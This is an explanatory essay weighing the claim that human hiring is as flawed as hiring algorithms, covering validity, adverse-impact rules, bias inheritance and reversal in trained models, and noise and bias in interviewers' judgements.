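# Is human hiring just as flawed? Comparing hiring algorithms with recruiters on subjectivity, biased samples and fit

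## How employers choose people and where algorithms come in

A hiring algorithm is software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants. Some are statistical models that a vendor fits to the records of an employer's staff. Others are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which an employer instructs to judge applications. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, report that an average job posting draws more than 100 candidates and that, by one count, over 250 AI tools for human resources (HR) are on the market.

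Critics object that hiring algorithms learn from subjective ratings, skewed records of past hires and a preference for people who fit in. Vendors and their supporters reply that human hiring has the same faults, perhaps to a greater degree. Judging that reply requires knowing what people and software each do in an ordinary hiring process, and what someone has measured when they call either one biased.

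### From advert to offer

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) divides hiring into four stages with loose boundaries: sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection.

Sourcing means gathering a pool of candidates. A recruiter or someone in HR writes the advert, sometimes from a language model's draft, and decides where to post it. Software then does much of the choosing. Ad delivery systems determine which job seekers see the vacancy, job platforms choose whom to recommend openings to, and search rankings determine which profiles a recruiter sees first. People who never see an advert rarely apply, so they are missing from every later count of who passed each stage.

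In screening, the employer narrows the pool to the few people it will interview. Recruiters traditionally did this by reading CVs, and most of the dispute about hiring algorithms concerns this stage. The simplest tools look for keywords, or ask whether applicants have a driving licence and reject those who don't. More complex tools have applicants play games on a phone, and either estimate traits from how they play or look for a resemblance to current employees. Asynchronous video interviews are also part of screening. The applicant records answers to set questions without an interviewer present, and a model infers traits from facial expressions, tone of voice and words.

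HR specialists and future colleagues still conduct most interviews, though candidates' answers to the screening questionnaire may shape the questions. In the selection stage, the manager who has the vacancy usually decides whether to make an offer. Software supports this decision by checking criminal records or social media and by estimating how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary.

Fabris and colleagues divide the process slightly differently. They put interviews under selection and add a stage after hiring, evaluation, in which managers review, promote or dismiss the people they hired. They include it because evaluation produces data for the next round of hiring. If a manager dismisses someone after four months, that short tenure goes into the records, and a vendor may later use them to train a screening model to predict tenure.

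### How many employers use such tools

Estimates of AI use in HR depend heavily on who answers and what counts as use. *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), from SHRM, the US association of HR professionals, reports that 46% of organisations expected to use AI somewhere in HR during the year. The research draws on more than 1,900 HR professionals, according to House (2026) in *The State of AI in HR in 2026*. The figure for recruiting alone is 27%, the highest for any HR function, ahead of HR technology at 21% and learning and development at 17% (SHRM, 2026). AI adoption is much higher among large employers than small ones, at 60% for organisations with 5,000 or more employees (SHRM, 2026).

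Even 27% probably overstates the share of employers that use software to assess applicants, because it includes organisations that use AI only to write job adverts.

Other surveys give much larger numbers. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment Process* reports a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, a company that sells help with CVs, in which nearly 80% of hiring managers said they used AI. Far fewer described anything like automatic rejection. 19% said that AI screens out some candidates by rules that people have set, and 6% said that it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Even where people set the rules, perhaps nobody opened the rejected CVs. *Artificial Intelligence in Talent Assessment and Selection* (Morelli, 2019) cites a 2019 survey by the consultancy Mercer, in which 40% of 7,300 professionals said that their organisations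 already used AI to screen or assess candidates. Use of AI in recruiting can hardly have fallen from 40% to 27% since then, so the surveys probably differed in their questions and respondents.

### How a vendor builds an assessment

Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of screening assessments in April 2019. Fifteen vendors offered assessments they could adapt to the client, and eight of those fifteen built their models from data about the client's past and current employees. Vendors have changed since, but the steps in building such a custom assessment are still worth examining in order, because people make most of the decisions.

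Suppose a retailer wants a model to help it choose sales staff. It has to define a good salesperson by something it has on record, such as monthly sales, annual review scores, or how long the person stayed. This is the target variable, the outcome the model will predict. Vendors generally left the choice of target variable to the client, whose options are often poor because many companies keep no thorough data on performance.

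The vendor then needs a training sample, a set of people whose records the model can learn from. It uses current employees, because nobody knows yet how applicants would perform. The employees take the assessment, and the vendor links each person's responses to that person's value on the target variable. Some employees refuse or can't spare the time, and those who take part may not resemble future applicants. The sample also leaves out everyone the retailer turned down in the past, because the retailer never saw them work.

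Machine learning starts only at this step. Each employee $i$ has a list of features $x_i$ (answers, reaction times, choices in a game) and an outcome $y_i$. A fitting procedure searches for a function $f$ that brings $f(x_i)$ close to $y_i$ across the sample. Its only measure of a good salesperson is the $y_i$ that the retailer supplied. If the retailer chose annual reviews as the outcome, $f$ predicts what a reviewer would write.

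Applicants take the same assessment, and $f$ turns each one's features into a score. Someone still has to decide how to use the scores. The retailer may interview everyone above a cut-off, in which case moving the cut-off changes who gets through even if the model stays the same. Or it may give recruiters a ranked list. Even without a cut-off, a low rank can hurt an applicant's chances, because recruiters may reach that application last or read it with the poor score in mind.

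A pre-built test spares the client most of this. The vendor develops one assessment on people from many companies and sells it for a type of job, or as a report on traits such as leadership or "grit". This suits employers with too few staff to train a model on, and the result doesn't depend on the oddities of one firm's records. But the vendor has to check its measure of grit against some other test of grit, and such tests agree only imperfectly. The test may also be a poor fit for the particular job. Pooling data from many firms reduces the variance of the estimates but biases them away from what any one firm needs. Several vendors sold a compromise in which experts read the client's job description and decided how much weight each trait should get. One of them, 8 and Above, profiled more than 60 traits from a 30-second video and combined them into a single score.

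An LLM screener skips nearly all of these steps. The employer gives the model a job advert, a CV and an instruction, for instance to rate the match from 1 to 10, and the model returns a number, perhaps with reasons. The employer doesn't choose a target variable or test its current staff. The model's developer trained it on a huge amount of general text, long before the vacancy existed. In one forerunner that Morelli describes, a company's software grouped millions of CVs by their similarity to a job posting or to one chosen person's profile. Because an LLM screener isn't trained on a single firm's performance reviews, it avoids their quirks, but nobody knows whether its scores predict job performance until someone checks.

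### Validity

That check concerns validity, which is how well a selection method's scores predict job performance. It applies to an interview or a recruiter's reading of a CV as much as to software. Psychologists commonly express validity as a correlation between scores and some measure of performance, where 0 means the scores don't help predict performance and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

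The standard reference in the United States is the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles discrimination at work, adopted them with other agencies in 1978. The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence (EEOC, 2024). A criterion-related study shows that test scores correlate with important elements of job performance, such as sales. A content study shows that the test is a fair sample of the work, as a coding exercise is for a programmer. A construct study shows that the test measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well.

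Criterion-related evidence for a hiring test is only as good as the criterion. A strong correlation with managers' ratings shows that the test predicts those ratings, but not necessarily that it predicts job performance. Even this kind of evidence was hard to find publicly in 2019. Of the 18 vendors that Raghavan and colleagues examined, 13 gave no information about validation on their websites, and two more said only that they had done it.

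### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Validity concerns whether a method picks good workers. A separate set of measures concerns who gets picked. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a stage, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document on hiring software, works through an example in which 80 White and 40 Black applicants take a personality test that an algorithm scores:

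| Group | Applicants | Advance | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80 | 48 | 60% | 1.0 |
| Black | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.5 |

Adverse impact is a substantial gap of this kind. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a gap is substantial when the impact ratio is below 0.8. The test in the example fails this rule because only 12 of the 40 Black applicants advanced, and it needed 20 to pass.

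The rule is crude, so under the Guidelines an employer can avoid a finding of adverse impact with a ratio below the threshold, or face one with a ratio above it. If five people from each of two groups apply and three advance from one group and two from the other, the ratio is 0.67, but one different decision could have closed the gap. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.9, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

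Differences between groups also compound across stages. If a group has an impact ratio of 0.9 at screening and 0.85 at interview, and the same comparison group has the highest selection rate at both, the combined ratio is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. The process as a whole then fails even though each stage passes. A vendor's figure for its own tool therefore cannot by itself show how the employer's whole process treats a group.

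These measures are well established in practice. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use an automated tool for employment decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from DCWP, the city department in charge, requires the audit to calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The EEOC plans to rescind the federal Uniform Guidelines through a final rule tentatively scheduled for November 2026, which would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind the Guidelines, covers adverse impact whether or not they are rescinded.

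### A gap is not the same as unequal treatment

Suppose the algorithm in the EEOC's example had advanced every applicant who held a certain certificate and no one else. If 60% of the White applicants and 30% of the Black applicants held it, the impact ratio would be 0.5, even though all applicants with the certificate got the same result. One could still object that the certificate may be useless for the job, or that past discrimination may explain why fewer Black applicants have it. But those would be objections to the criterion, not to unequal treatment of applicants who are equal on it.

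Two groups can also have equal selection rates even when qualified applicants from one group are less likely to advance. For example, groups A and B might each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in A and 70 in B. If a recruiter advances 50 qualified applicants from each group, the impact ratio is 1.0, but 20 qualified applicants from B are left out, compared with none from A.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a neutral procedure shuts out one group disproportionately. An employer may defend a procedure that has a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job. Raghavan and colleagues warn against conflating discrimination with the four-fifths rule. Every vendor in their sample that made a concrete claim about bias meant equal outcomes under that rule. HireVue and pymetrics, for example, built a model,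 compared selection rates across groups, removed or gave less weight to the features most closely correlated with race or sex, and tested again. This can close the gap in selection rates, but it doesn't rule out what psychologists call differential validity, where a model ranks people more accurately within one group than another.

To detect unequal treatment directly, a researcher needs applicants who differ only in group membership. Real applicants always differ in other ways too, so researchers invent applicants. In a matched-application study (also known as a correspondence study), they write applications with equivalent qualifications, vary a signal of group membership such as the name, send the applications to real vacancies and count how often employers respond to each version. If the researchers assign the names at random, a consistent difference in responses must come from the signal.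 Researchers can test software the same way by running a single CV through a model many times under different names and comparing the scores. Because the invented applicants have equal qualifications, the method cannot detect a gap that arises from differences between real applicants' CVs, such as the one the certificate produced.

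## The argument that human hiring has the same flaws

Raghavan and colleagues describe several ways a custom assessment can go wrong. Job evaluations, a common target variable, can be biased against minorities. A model trained on current employees selects more people like them, and some vendors go further and look for applicants who fit in with a particular team. But Raghavan and colleagues concede that the alternatives aren't clearly better, because nobody can define an objective measure of a good employee, let alone collect data on one. They also report the reply from vendors and advocates that subjective evaluations, biased historical samples and an emphasis on fit are "equally present, if not more so" in traditional hiring.

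Raghavan and colleagues report this argument without testing it, and they cite only one source for it.

### Where the claim comes from

The source is *Should Companies Use AI to Assess Job Candidates?*, a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article by the business psychologist Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic and Reece Akhtar. ManpowerGroup, the staffing firm that employed Chamorro-Premuzic as its chief talent scientist, describes it as a blog about how AI can reduce the cost of making accurate predictions about a person's potential. That claim is about cost and accuracy, but to show that recruiters are at least as subjective as software, or learn from samples at least as skewed, someone would have to measure both recruiters and software.

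Both men have a commercial interest in the answer. ManpowerGroup uses AI to help companies vet candidates, as Gharib reported in *ManpowerGroup is using A.I. to help companies vet new potential employees* (2022). Chamorro-Premuzic also co-founded the assessment firm Deeper Signals, and Akhtar is its chief executive. They may still be right, but an employer would want independent evidence.

Chamorro-Premuzic came close to all three points in an interview for The Naked Scientists' *Recruiting using AI* (2022). On subjective evaluation, he argued that recruiters can always find an explanation for rejecting someone, such as a lack of confidence or eye contact, and may sincerely believe it. He called the human brain "the only truly black box algorithm". On samples, he said that people who judge a hiring method by their own experience rely on a sample of one. He also objected to choosing people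 by their CVs and degrees, because in his view most graduates of places like Oxford and Harvard come from rich families. His view of fit was different, as he described a person's fit with a team or organisation as something to predict, alongside job performance. He seems to think that people judge fit badly, not that they shouldn't judge it.

Other advocates emphasise different human faults. Ethical Systems' *The Problem with Hiring Algorithms* reports that Loren Larsen, then chief technology officer of the video-interview vendor HireVue, said he would rather be screened by a fair algorithm than have the result depend on how tired the recruiter was that day. Tiredness causes noise, which isn't among the three faults on the list, and Larsen assumed that the algorithm would be fair.

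Akhtar, in *Can AI Replace Human Judgment in Hiring?*, reviewed in June 2026, relies on research going back to the 1950s. He writes that combining hiring data by algorithm consistently beats experts who make the same decision by unstructured, holistic judgement. But a better way of combining information is little evidence of how good the information is. If a manager scores an applicant's answers to four interview questions, a formula that adds up the scores may well predict performance better than the manager's overall impression, but the scores are still the manager's opinions.

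Chamorro-Premuzic has sounded more cautious lately. His January 2026 article in *Harvard Business Review* is titled *AI Has Made Hiring Worse—But It Can Still Help*, and its summary warns companies against treating AI as a cure-all.

### The premises and three conclusions

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Human hiring relies on subjective evaluation.
2. Recruiters and managers learn from a biased sample of people.
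3. They reward fit.
4. They do these things at least as much as the tools do.
5. An employer should judge a tool against the process it would replace.

The first three are easy to believe. An interviewer's rating is a judgement, a manager never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed, and many recruiters openly look for people who will fit in. The fourth is much harder to prove because it concerns amounts. The fifth is a rule for deciding, so no data on hiring could prove it.

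People draw at least three conclusions from these premises and often fail to distinguish them. The most modest is that subjectivity, skewed samples and fit give an employer no reason to prefer its recruiters to the tool. This does follow, because if the tool would replace the recruiters and is no worse than they are on any of these three points, none of the points favours the recruiters.

A bolder conclusion is that the tool is better. That doesn't follow, even if all five premises are true. Let $h_k$ be the harm that fault $k$ does in the human process and $t_k$ the harm it does in the tool. The premises give $t_k \le h_k$ for subjectivity, skewed samples and fit. But the tool does less harm overall only if

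$$\sum_k t_k < \sum_k h_k,$$

where the sum runs over every fault that matters, including any that nobody has thought to list. Consider a lottery. It uses no subjective ratings, learns from no past hires and ignores fit, so it beats any recruiter on all three counts. It is also useless for finding a good salesperson. Eric Siegel, a machine-learning expert whom Ethical Systems interviewed about HireVue, made a similar point when he called bias secondary to "the snake oil question" of whether the system can predict anything.

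The third conclusion is that recruiters' faults excuse the algorithm's. Vendors rarely say this outright, but an applicant will hear it if she complains about a biased rating and the employer answers that recruiters are biased too. Answering a charge by pointing out that someone else is guilty of the same thing is called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". It is a fallacy when the question is whether a fault is acceptable, because two employers can both be in the wrong. An employer choosing between recruiters and an algorithm does need to know about the recruiters' faults, but those faults don't answer the applicant's complaint.

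Under US law, the comparison with past practice isn't an excuse either. Raghavan and colleagues explain that even an employer that shows a procedure with a disparate impact to be job-related can lose if the plaintiff identifies another procedure that would have had less adverse impact at little cost. The test depends on what the employer could have used, regardless of what it did before. It may even be stricter for software than for recruiters, because a vendor can often easily search for a version of its model that is nearly as accurate and has a smaller gap between groups, while nobody can adjust and retest a recruiter's judgment in the same way. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that an employer might therefore be liable for not using such a version.

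### Does a tool copy the people it learns from?

The best-known objection to the vendors is that a tool inherits the faults of the people whose judgements it learns from. Hilligoss, a Harvard law student writing on the labour blog OnLabor, argues that vendors could truthfully claim to remove human bias only if there were no human bias to begin with. A model finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions, so biased decisions in the data produce biased scores. She gives the example of a CV-screening tool that identified being called Jared and having played lacrosse as strong predictors of success. Amazon abandoned another tool, which had learned from ten years of applicants' CVs and marked down people who had attended women's colleges or belonged to women's clubs.

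The objection that hiring algorithms copy recruiters' biases is strong against a vendor who promises unbiased hiring. It is much weaker against a vendor who claims only to be no worse than recruiters, because an algorithm that perfectly copied a biased recruiter would be exactly as biased as that recruiter.

A critic who claims the tool is worse would have to show that copying the fault enlarges it, which can happen. Suppose managers often choose between two equally qualified applicants, one from group A and one from group B, and they pick the applicant from A 55 times in 100. A model that learns from these choices will give the applicant from A a slightly higher score. If the employer then interviews whoever scores higher, the applicant from A will get the interview every time, even though the model has estimated the managers' slight preference correctly.

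Copying isn't inevitable either. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that a model can even favour the group that managers discriminated against. In their account a manager sees an applicant's recorded features $X$, such as qualifications, and also something unrecorded, $U$, such as how the applicant came across in conversation. The manager estimates productivity $Y$ from both and hires the applicant if

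$$E[Y \mid X, U, R] \ge c + \tau R.$$

Here $c$ is the ordinary threshold, $R$ is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and $\tau$ is the extra productivity that a biased manager demands of that group. A data scientist later sees $X$ and $R$, but sees $Y$ only for people the manager hired.

A small example shows what happens next. Imagine applicants from groups A and B with identical CVs. In both groups their true productivity is spread evenly between 30 and 70, so the average is 50, and the manager can tell from the interview where each person falls. She hires people from A who reach 50 but demands 60 from B. She therefore hires half of the applicants from A, whose productivity averages 60, and a quarter of those from B, whose productivity averages 65. What a model learns from her records depends on what the vendor trains it to predict:

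| The model predicts | Group A | Group B | It favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the manager hired the person | 50% | 25% | A |
| Productivity, with everyone rejected counted as 0 | 30 | 16.25 | A |
| Productivity, among people hired | 60 | 65 | B |
| Reviewers' ratings of people hired, if reviewers mark B down by 10 | 60 | 55 | A |

A model that predicts the manager's decisions, or that counts everyone she rejected as unproductive, copies her bias. A model that predicts the productivity of the people she hired favors group B instead, because she hired only the very best of B and the model generalizes from them to the rest of the group. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and in their model it grows with the manager's bias. The reversal doesn't make the predictions accurate, since the model in the example overestimates both groups, and B by more.

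The last row of the table shows how easily the reversal can fail. Rambachan and Roth assume that nobody's bias affects the recorded outcome, but they say such bias is often a serious concern in practice. Sales figures may nearly meet this assumption, unless managers give some staff better territories. Annual reviews are much less likely to meet it. The proof also requires that the model can use group membership or infer it from other features. Otherwise, the effect may go either way.

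Their test on real data used records of searches by New York police between 2008 and 2013. They deleted some of the records to simulate officers with varying degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias rose, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model that predicted whether officers would search someone put more African Americans there. This confirms that the mechanism can work with real records, not only in an equation, but it doesn't show how many hiring tools behave this way.

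So a critic who raises the inheritance objection needs to find out what the tool predicts. The objection is strongest against models that predict past hiring decisions. It still has force against models that predict managers' reviews, but less against models that predict something a manager's opinion doesn't affect.

Advocates of hiring algorithms admit that employers often can't supply the outcome data these tools need. According to The People Space's *AI – the recruitment manager's new colleague for humanising hiring*, Chamorro-Premuzic, Akhtar and Leutner say that recruiters often don't know how to define talent or performance and haven't turned their definitions into objective measures. Without such data, they say, nobody can train a reliable and valid algorithm. The subjectivity they criticise in human hiring is therefore also an obstacle to building the tools.

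### The same kind of fault in different amounts

Showing that recruiters and tools have the same kind of fault doesn't show how much of it each has. Two thermometers can both be inaccurate, one by a tenth of a degree and the other by ten degrees. "Equally present, if not more so" is a claim about amounts, so supporting it would require measuring a particular tool and a particular human process on the same scale.

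The available research hasn't settled whether human hiring is generally as flawed as algorithmic hiring. Fabris and colleagues find that most work on the subject takes either an optimistic view, in which algorithms replace biased recruiters, or a pessimistic one, in which they automate discrimination. They write that the question of whether algorithmic hiring can be less biased than low-tech alternatives, and which types can be, "currently remains unanswered". The type matters because hiring tools differ widely, and so do human methods. A model that predicts sales may be less subjective than an unplanned chat with a manager and more subjective than a marked work test. An LLM screener can't have learned from the employer's own skewed sample, though it may have learned other biases from its general training text.

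It also matters which part of the process the tool replaces. Suppose a retailer replaces its recruiter with a screening model trained on managers' annual reviews of staff, and managers still interview the applicants who pass. The managers' opinions now influence who gets an interview as well as who gets the job. The recruiter may have had different biases, so she might have passed an applicant whom managers tend to underrate, and that applicant might then have impressed a manager in person. With the model, the same applicant may never reach the interview, even if the model is no more biased than the recruiter was. People could therefore be at least as bad as the model at screening, and replacing them could still make the whole process worse.

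### Faults that the tools add

Even a tool that does better on all three counts may bring problems that recruiters don't have. Solove and Matsumi (2024) call the general appeal to human failings the "Awful Human Argument" and criticise it in many fields besides hiring. They contend that machines often create new problems and distract from what is wrong with the underlying decision. In hiring, one such problem is that many employers using the same tool may all reject the same person.

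Attempts to remove bias can introduce a new fault. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) describes a study of admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. The study examined a type of algorithm that must select men and women at equal rates without using an applicant's sex. The algorithm instead used the subfield that applicants wanted to study, favouring those that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This made the overall rates equal, but it disadvantaged women who applied to work on machine learning, the subfield where the programme most lacked women. A prejudiced professor might have marked such an applicant down for being a woman, but would be unlikely to do so because her field had too few women.

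Some commercial hiring vendors do something similar. HireVue and pymetrics remove features that correlate with sex or race, and Raghavan and colleagues liken their methods to this family of algorithms. The paper doesn't show that either vendor's product had the same side effect.

People may also trust numbers too much. Luke Stark, a researcher at Microsoft when Ethical Systems quoted him, worried that the "charisma of numbers" would make employers overconfident in convincing-looking scores that science doesn't support. A recruiter's hunch can be just as wrong, but a colleague may find it easier to argue with.

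### Comparing real options

The rule that an employer should judge a tool against what it would replace has a respected precedent in economics. Harold Demsetz set out the idea in a 1969 essay quoted by Conversable Economist (2021), an economics blog. He criticised economists who compared an existing arrangement with an ideal, found that it fell short and concluded that it was inefficient. He called this the nirvana approach. He preferred choosing between real arrangements, all of which have defects, and called this the comparative institution approach.

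Demsetz thought the nirvana approach was prone to three fallacies, all of which can arise in the debate over hiring. A critic who finds subjective ratings in a vendor's training data and concludes that the employer should go back to its recruiters may be committing the "grass greener fallacy" by assuming that recruiters do better. Someone who wants objective performance data on every employee, without asking what it would cost to collect, expects a "free lunch". Someone whose plan works only if managers give up their prejudices assumes that "people could be different". Vendors can also compare a real process with an ideal one, as when they contrast tired, prejudiced recruiters with the tool as it is supposed to work.

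Demsetz's approach also requires comparing a tool with more than the present process. He allowed the use of an ideal as a yardstick, as long as one measures "all practical alternatives of interest" against it. For an employer, these include better human hiring as well as its current process. It could, for instance, ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers by a fixed guide. If the current process is very bad, a mediocre tool will beat it, but so will many other alternatives.

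In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) apply the comparative approach to government. They describe human decision-making as an algorithm too, and ask which kind will work better, not whether the digital kind is perfect. In a shorter essay, *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), they call for a side-by-side comparison with existing processes. This is close to the vendors' position, but they also say officials should decide case by case and ask whether a particular use would lead to "demonstrable improvements over the status quo". A vendor who shows only that recruiters have the same faults has not shown an improvement.

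### Whether algorithms face a double standard

Philosophers have a closely related dispute about transparency. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) suspect that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We usually accept a person's explanation in terms of beliefs and aims, without asking what went on in the brain. Zerilli and colleagues think that software should offer the same sort of explanation. On this view, a rejected applicant could expect to hear that the job needed sales experience and she had none, but not to see the model's internal weights.

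There is good evidence that people misread their own reasons. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Young (2022) reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide, and so demand explanations from algorithms but not from recruiters, judges or doctors.

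Peters nevertheless rejects the conclusion that people and software are equally opaque. He argues that people who give a reason often commit themselves to acting on it afterwards. A recruiter who has told one applicant that the job needs two years' experience will feel some pressure to apply that rule to the next. Her explanation can therefore become a fair guide to her later decisions even if it was inaccurate when she gave it. Software typically explains a complex model by using a second, simpler model to approximate it and list the factors that seem to have mattered, but this doesn't change how the complex model makes later decisions. Because the simpler model gives only an approximation, this also counts against Chamorro-Premuzic's statement in the Naked Scientists interview that one can always reverse-engineer an AI's decision. Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent,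 and he accepts that algorithms might still be more accurate or trustworthy overall.

There are reasons to demand more transparency from software than from a person, even if the software is no more opaque. If a screening model fails because of a technical detail, an engineer will need to look inside to repair it, because an explanation in terms of aims and reasons won't help. An employer may also examine a model more closely than a recruiter's mind, because the recruiter has a right to privacy and the model doesn't.

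In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates the case made by Zerilli and colleagues as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and the second is that, if so, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. The argument about hiring has the same structure, with the three faults in place of transparency. Hill disputes the second premise. He argues that human prejudice is fairly stable and uniform, so we know roughly what may lie behind an opaque human decision, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may discriminate in new ways that are harder to find. He concedes that the reply that humans are racist too would be powerful if the only worry were that AI would be racist in the way humans are.

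Hill offers no measurements, and predictable prejudice still keeps people from getting jobs. But his criteria help distinguish between hiring tools. An employer that keeps one version of a model for years can learn from experience how it treats applicants. It can't do this with an LLM screener if the developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

### Fairness in a world that is already unfair

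Fazelpour and Lipton draw on a distinction from political philosophy that is much like Demsetz's. An ideal approach starts from a picture of a just world and tries to close the gap between it and reality. A non-ideal approach starts from an injustice that people complain about, looks for its causes and works out who should correct it. Fazelpour and Lipton think that most research on fair algorithms follows the ideal approach on a small scale. Researchers choose a form of equality between groups and adjust the model until it comes close enough. Companies can then use the result to certify their systems as fair. Fazelpour and Lipton note that pymetrics relied on a single measure of equality when it advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias".

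The first half of this criticism may appeal to vendors, since falling short of a perfectly fair world is a poor reason to reject a tool. But Fazelpour and Lipton also want anyone who introduces a model to consider its effects on the whole process over time, including how people use the scores. They also ask who is responsible for what. If a retailer's annual reviews are biased against some of its staff, the retailer is responsible for those reviews whether or not it trains a model on them. If its recruiters are biased too, it has both problems to correct.

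They also point out that some injustices don't depend on a comparison. A judge who refuses parole to every prisoner, whatever the facts of the case, treats them all equally but still wrongs many of them. Similarly, if a hiring model rejects a well-qualified applicant for a reason unrelated to the job, she has a legitimate complaint even if the model treats every group alike and the recruiter it replaced would have rejected her too.

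## Subjective evaluation by interviewers, managers and models

An interviewer's impression of an applicant is subjective because it depends on the interviewer's judgement rather than a fixed standard that someone else could check. Managers' annual reviews are subjective in the same way, and many hiring algorithms learn to predict them. People who call a rating subjective may mean that it is biased, that another rater would have given a different one, or that the rater had no rule to follow. Software can fix one of these problems without fixing the others.

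### Bias, noise and discretion

Bias is error in a consistent direction. If all the interviewers at a firm mark quiet applicants down, asking more of them won't correct it. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, as when two interviewers give one applicant a 6 and a 9. Discretion is freedom to depart from a rule, as when a manager hires someone despite a poor test score. Discretion lets in both bias and noise, but it isn't itself an error, because it also allows a recruiter to consider an applicant who lacks the required certificate but has taught the course that leads to it.

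Bias and noise combine in a simple way. Suppose $n$ interviewers score an applicant whose true suitability is $\theta$. Interviewer $i$ gives the score $s_i$, and the average score is $\bar{s}$. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\theta)^2 = (\bar{s}-\theta)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2.$$

The left side is the mean squared error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the squared noise.

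If an applicant deserves 70 out of 100 and four interviewers give scores of 58, 62, 70 and 74, their errors are −12, −8, 0 and 4. The mean squared error is (144 + 64 + 0 + 16) / 4 = 56. The average score is 66, which is 4 too low, so the squared bias is 16. The scores differ from that average by 8, 4, 4 and 8, so the squared noise is 40, and the squared bias and squared noise add up to the mean squared error.

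If the firm picks one of the four at random to decide, it can expect a squared error of 56. Averaging all four scores reduces the error to 16, because it removes the noise and leaves the bias. A program that gave this applicant 60 every time would have no noise, but its squared error would be 100.

In real hiring nobody knows $\theta$. Comparing two ratings of the same person is enough to reveal noise, but detecting bias requires an independent measure of $\theta$. So a vendor can easily show that its tool is consistent, and an employer may mistake this for accuracy.

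### How well interviewers agree and predict

Researchers often measure agreement by interrater reliability, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same applicants. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, puts it at about 0.60 for highly trained people who rate job applications. At that level, about 40% of the variation in one rater's scores is not shared with the other's. Ordinary recruiters may do worse. HRreview's *Research finds that recruiters are not consistent when reviewing resumes* reports an average agreement of 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but this is a trade-press account of one study and deserves little weight. Both figures are for written applications. Interviewers who meet an applicant separately have another reason to disagree,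 because they ask different questions and hear different answers.

Some of the noise comes from interview order. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2025), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied admission and hiring interviews where candidates were assigned to interviewers and time slots almost at random. Candidates got lower ratings when the same interviewer's other candidates were stronger, and the candidate immediately before them mattered most. The pattern fits a contrast effect, in which an interviewer judges each candidate against one she remembers. Some candidates were rejected because of who was interviewed before them.

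Interviewers can be confident even when they have learned nothing. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Dana, Dawes and Peterson asked students to predict two fellow students' semester grades. The participants had background information on both, including earlier grades, and interviewed one of them. In one version of the experiment, the interviewee secretly used a random system to answer. The interviewers were just as confident in their impressions as they were after honest answers, and interviewing made predictions worse. Dana and colleagues think that people can make sense of almost anything an interviewee says, and that the resulting impression dilutes better evidence. In a later study, participants preferred a random interview to no interview. Because the participants were students predicting grades, not professional recruiters, the experiments are better evidence of why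 people trust interviews than of how much harm interviews do at work.

For job performance there is far more data. By 1994, McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, could already pool 245 correlations from 86,311 people. Most later research distinguishes structured interviews, with the same job-related questions and the same scoring guide for every applicant, from unstructured ones. The standard summary for two decades was a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Paul Sackett and three colleagues revised it in 2022, and Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the two groups of estimates side by side:

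| Selection method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Low end, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Background questionnaire scored by a formula fitted to data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

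Validity differs from one workplace to another, and the last column gives the level that about nine in ten settings should exceed.

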